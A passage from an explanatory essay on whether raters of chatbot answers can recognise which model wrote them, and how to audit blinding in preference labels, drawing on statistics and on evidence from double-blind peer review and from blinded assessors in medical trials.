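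Scientific conferences accept a similar risk when they keep expert reviewers for their knowledge, because experts on a paper's topic are also more likely to guess its authors. At ASE, experts made a guess in 19.0% of their reviews, compared with 7.1% for reviewers with only a general knowledge of the topic. The experts' guesses were not significantly more accurate, but they guessed more often, so about 14% of their reviews contained a correct guess, compared with 4% for the other group.

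The case for excluding frequent users is that collecting more votes reduces random error but not a shared bias. Suppose model A writes the better answer in 55% of pairs. Frequent users choose the better answer 75% of the time, so A should win 52.5% of their votes. If recognition gives model B an extra three percentage points, as in the earlier example, A wins only 49.5% and ranks below B. Suppose less skilled raters choose the better answer 65% of the time and recognize neither model. They give A 51.5% of their votes, which ranks the models correctly, but confirming that ranking takes about 2.8 times as many votes as it would with unbiased frequent users.

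This argument assumes that less skilled raters make random mistakes. If confident, well-organized text misleads them, as in the imitation study, their errors would favor particular models too. A better policy is often to keep frequent users but assign them to comparisons that leave out the chatbot they use. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day could compare Claude with Gemini. This won't work for comparisons that include the most popular chatbot if every rater uses it. Raters can also still recognize or dislike the other chatbots.

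### Asking raters to guess

An audit checks whether raters worked out the sources despite these precautions. Once a rater's vote is final, the researcher asks the rater which model wrote each answer and why they think so. The rater should be able to answer "don't know", and any list of possible models should include some that are not in the comparison. The researcher then calculates the blinding index for each model, as described earlier.

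Le Goues and colleagues acknowledge that asking reviewers about authorship may have prompted them to think about it. This risk is greater for raters who judge hundreds of pairs. Asking only after the last few pairs of a session reduces the risk, but a rater who expects the question in her next session may still start looking for clues.

Raters' reasons for their guesses show what needs fixing. If they cite a name in the text, a better filter would help, and if they cite a model's favorite phrase, the researcher could remove it. When ASE asked reviewers the basis for their guesses, they mentioned the paper's topic 75 times, references to earlier work, data or code 31 times, having already read or reviewed a draft 21 times, and having seen a talk three times. Most of these clues have no equivalent in an ordinary chat answer.

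Between 74% and 90% of the reviews at the three conferences contained no correct guess, mostly because the reviewer did not guess. When reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. With so many possible authors, few of those guesses could be right by luck. A rater who knows that the answers come from two particular models has an even chance of guessing correctly, so the same accuracy would be weaker evidence that the rater had recognized the models.

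An audit can also find the items that prompt the most guesses. At PLDI, 13% of the papers accounted for 40% of the guesses. If a small share of answers likewise revealed which chatbot wrote them, a researcher could rewrite or drop those answers. But dropping them could bias the comparison if they were also the model's best or worst answers.

An audit showing that blinding held may become outdated as tools improve. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models can detect signs of authorship in anonymous papers, more easily in some fields than in others, and calls anonymous review a "probabilistic safeguard" rather than a guarantee. Raters could use such tools too. Recognition may also vary by type of prompt, so a good result on recipes might not apply to poems.

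### How many guesses an audit needs

Suppose that raters must choose between two models and are right 55% of the time, an index of 0.10. The number of independent guesses needed to tell this from 50% is

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting stronger recognition takes far fewer guesses, about 190 for an accuracy of 60% and fewer than 50 for 70%.

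Guesses by the same person are not independent, because someone who knows a model's style will be right again and again. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of guesses per rater and ρ is the correlation between two guesses by the same rater. A ρ of 0.05 means that a rater's true accuracy typically differs from the average by about 11 percentage points. The table shows what an audit then needs to detect an accuracy of 55%.

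| Guesses per rater | Total guesses | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 10 | 1,130 | 113 |
| 20 | 1,520 | 76 |
| 100 | 4,640 | 46 |

The audit needs at least 39 people, however many guesses each person makes. If each of the 12 raters in the study by Yang and colleagues had guessed the source of all 200 pairs, their 2,400 guesses would have given about as much information as 220 independent ones. That is enough to detect an accuracy of 60% but not 55%. Raters judging the same pairs would also tend to make the same mistakes, which would reduce the equivalent number of independent guesses below 220.

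A non-significant result does not prove that the blinding held, so it is more useful to also report an upper limit on the gain from recognition. If exactly half of 780 independent guesses are right, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, so the index could be as high as 0.07. In the earlier example, printing the true names added 10 percentage points to a model's share of the votes. If suspecting a name has no more effect than seeing it, the gain from recognition at an index of 0.07 would be at most about 0.7 percentage points, or 5 Elo points.

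### What guesses can't prove

Researchers can also use the audit to compare votes where raters said they recognized a model with votes where they didn't. Suppose model A wins 62% of the votes when raters say they recognized it and 50% when they don't. Bias may explain the difference, but raters may also have guessed A because they liked the answer. Regular users may recognize A's style and sincerely prefer it. Or A may be easiest to recognize when it writes a long, careful answer, which deserves to win more often.

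The conference data show how hard these explanations are to separate. The table gives the share of papers that each conference accepted.

| Reviewers' guesses about a paper | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guesses | 21.2% | 20.7% | 6.8% |
| At least one correct guess | 22.0% | 31.6% | 22.3% |
| Only wrong guesses | 23.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

PLDI accepted papers more than three times as often when reviewers guessed who wrote them, even when all the guesses were wrong. Reviewers might favor a paper because they wrongly believe a famous researcher wrote it. But Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also be quicker to name a well-known researcher when they admire the work. At ASE, acceptance rates hardly varied with the guesses.

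Deleting the votes of raters who guessed correctly can make the bias worse. If raters cannot tell the models apart and guess that A wrote whichever answer they prefer, they are correct exactly when A wins. Deleting those votes would leave only the ones that A lost. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* states that no analysis can reliably correct a medical trial once knowledge of the treatment has biased it, and the same caution applies to preference labeling.

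Random assignment avoids the problem because the researcher, not the rater, decides who sees which version. If a random half of the raters see normalized answers, both halves should contain similar shares of regular users and of people who credit A with every good answer. Apart from chance, any difference in the votes then comes from the normalization. Such a difference shows that the removed features affected votes, but not that raters used them to recognize the model. Randomly assigned source labels, as in the experiments described earlier, test identity bias more directly.

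Researchers can run a related test on an AI judge by having it judge the same pairs twice. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges compare answers about invented conflicts between countries, then judge some of the pairs again with the countries' names hidden. The scores changed little. People might remember a pair they had already judged, so a test with human raters needs separate groups.

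### Experiments in peer review

No comparable trial of blinding appears to exist for preference labels, but researchers have run several on peer review. In the largest recent one, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split a conference's reviewers into a group that could see the authors' names (single-blind review) and a group that could not (double-blind review). The experiment covered 500 papers, nearly all with two reviews from each group.

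Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by authors at top universities and companies. Adjusted for quality, the odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high for famous authors, 1.58 times as high for top universities and 2.10 times as high for top companies. A paper that otherwise had a 25% chance of a positive review would have about a 35% chance with a famous author, 34% with an author at a top university and 41% with an author at a top company.

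The two groups did not differ significantly in their average scores or in how they treated papers with a female author. Bias can leave the average unchanged if it raises some papers' scores and lowers others. This always happens in pairwise votes, because an extra win for one model is an extra loss for another.

Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality using each paper's double-blind reviews, but two such reviewers agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, show that if famous authors do write better papers, a noisy quality score captures only part of their advantage, and the rest may look like an effect of their names. In simulations without any bias, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time could do so 50% of the time or more.

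Reviewers also saw the names when choosing which papers they wanted to review, so the same paper may have attracted different reviewers in each group. Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that the reported bias is false. They recommend directly comparing the two groups' reviews of the same papers, without estimating quality. Researchers testing preference labels should do the same by assigning raters to groups at random, regardless of their interests, and showing each group the same pairs of answers.

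Okike and colleagues' 2016 experiment, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, came closer to this design. A medical journal sent reviewers an invented study, supposedly by two past presidents of a surgeons' academy. Of the 119 people who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favorable than those who did not. Everyone read the same manuscript, so differences in quality cannot explain the result. But the experiment used only one manuscript, and its supposed authors were unusually prestigious.

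In a much larger trial in the late 1980s, Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at an economics journal to single-blind or double-blind review. Blinding made no significant difference for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers saw their names. A preference for prestige alone would not produce this pattern. In preference labels, too, the best-known brand may not gain the most from being recognized.

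Evidence from conferences that changed their rules is weaker, because other things also change from year to year. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) studied 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that adopted double-blind review in 2018. After the change, the most prestigious authors received significantly lower scores. Earlier, two other teams analyzed the same data from the database conference SIGMOD and reached opposite conclusions about whether double-blind review had affected senior authors.

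These studies make it plausible that knowing the author changes some judgments of text. Like the experiments with printed labels, they don't show how large the effect would be in a blind vote. Reviewers may also consider an author's career or reputation, which matters less when the author is a chatbot.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

Medical trials are a closer parallel in one respect, because assessors often have to make subjective judgments about patients, such as whether a wound has healed well. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) reviewed trials that used both blinded assessors and assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received.

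On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Yet in a typical trial the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of their judgments, and the exaggeration came from misclassifying about 3% of the patients. A small share of wrong judgments can matter this much if most of them favor the same side. Suppose that 20 of 100 treated patients and 25 of 100 untreated patients fail to improve. The odds ratio is

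(20/80) / (25/75) = 0.75

If an assessor wrongly counts three treated patients as improved and three untreated patients as not improved, it becomes

(17/83) / (28/72) ≈ 0.53

The assessor has misjudged only 3% of the patients, but the odds ratio is 30% lower. For the same reason, high agreement between raters who know the models' names and raters who don't would not show that the names are harmless, so researchers also need to check which model the disagreements favor.

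Later reviews are less consistent. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined studies using a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit of treatment.

| Comparison of unblinded and blinded assessors | Ratio (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | moderate |
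| Between different trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | low |
| Between different trials, adjusted | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | very low |

The adjusted figure suggests no exaggeration, but it comes from one study and its interval is wide. Comparisons within a trial are more convincing because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the results of the same trial, whereas trials with and without blinding may differ in many other ways.

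The best-known null result also came from comparing different trials. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) found no average difference between trials with and without blinded patients, healthcare providers or assessors. The paper suggests that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that the method missed a real effect, and still recommends blinding as a precaution. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that a lack of blinding can bias subjective results, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. The lack of an average difference could therefore be due to biases that cancel out.

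The kind of outcome may explain some of the disagreement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessment made no difference for objective and subjective outcomes combined (ratio 1.01), but the ratio for subjective yes-or-no outcomes was 0.64. The 0.64 comes from one study and corresponds to the 36% exaggeration that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reported, so it may not be independent evidence.

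Most preference labels are subjective, so the results for subjective outcomes are more relevant. A ratio of 0.86 would shift an even split of votes to 54% for the favored model, and a ratio of 0.64 would shift it to 61%. These figures probably overstate the bias in blind votes, because raters can only suspect which model wrote a response. Assessors also tend to share the hope that a new treatment works, whereas raters may disagree about which chatbot they want to win.
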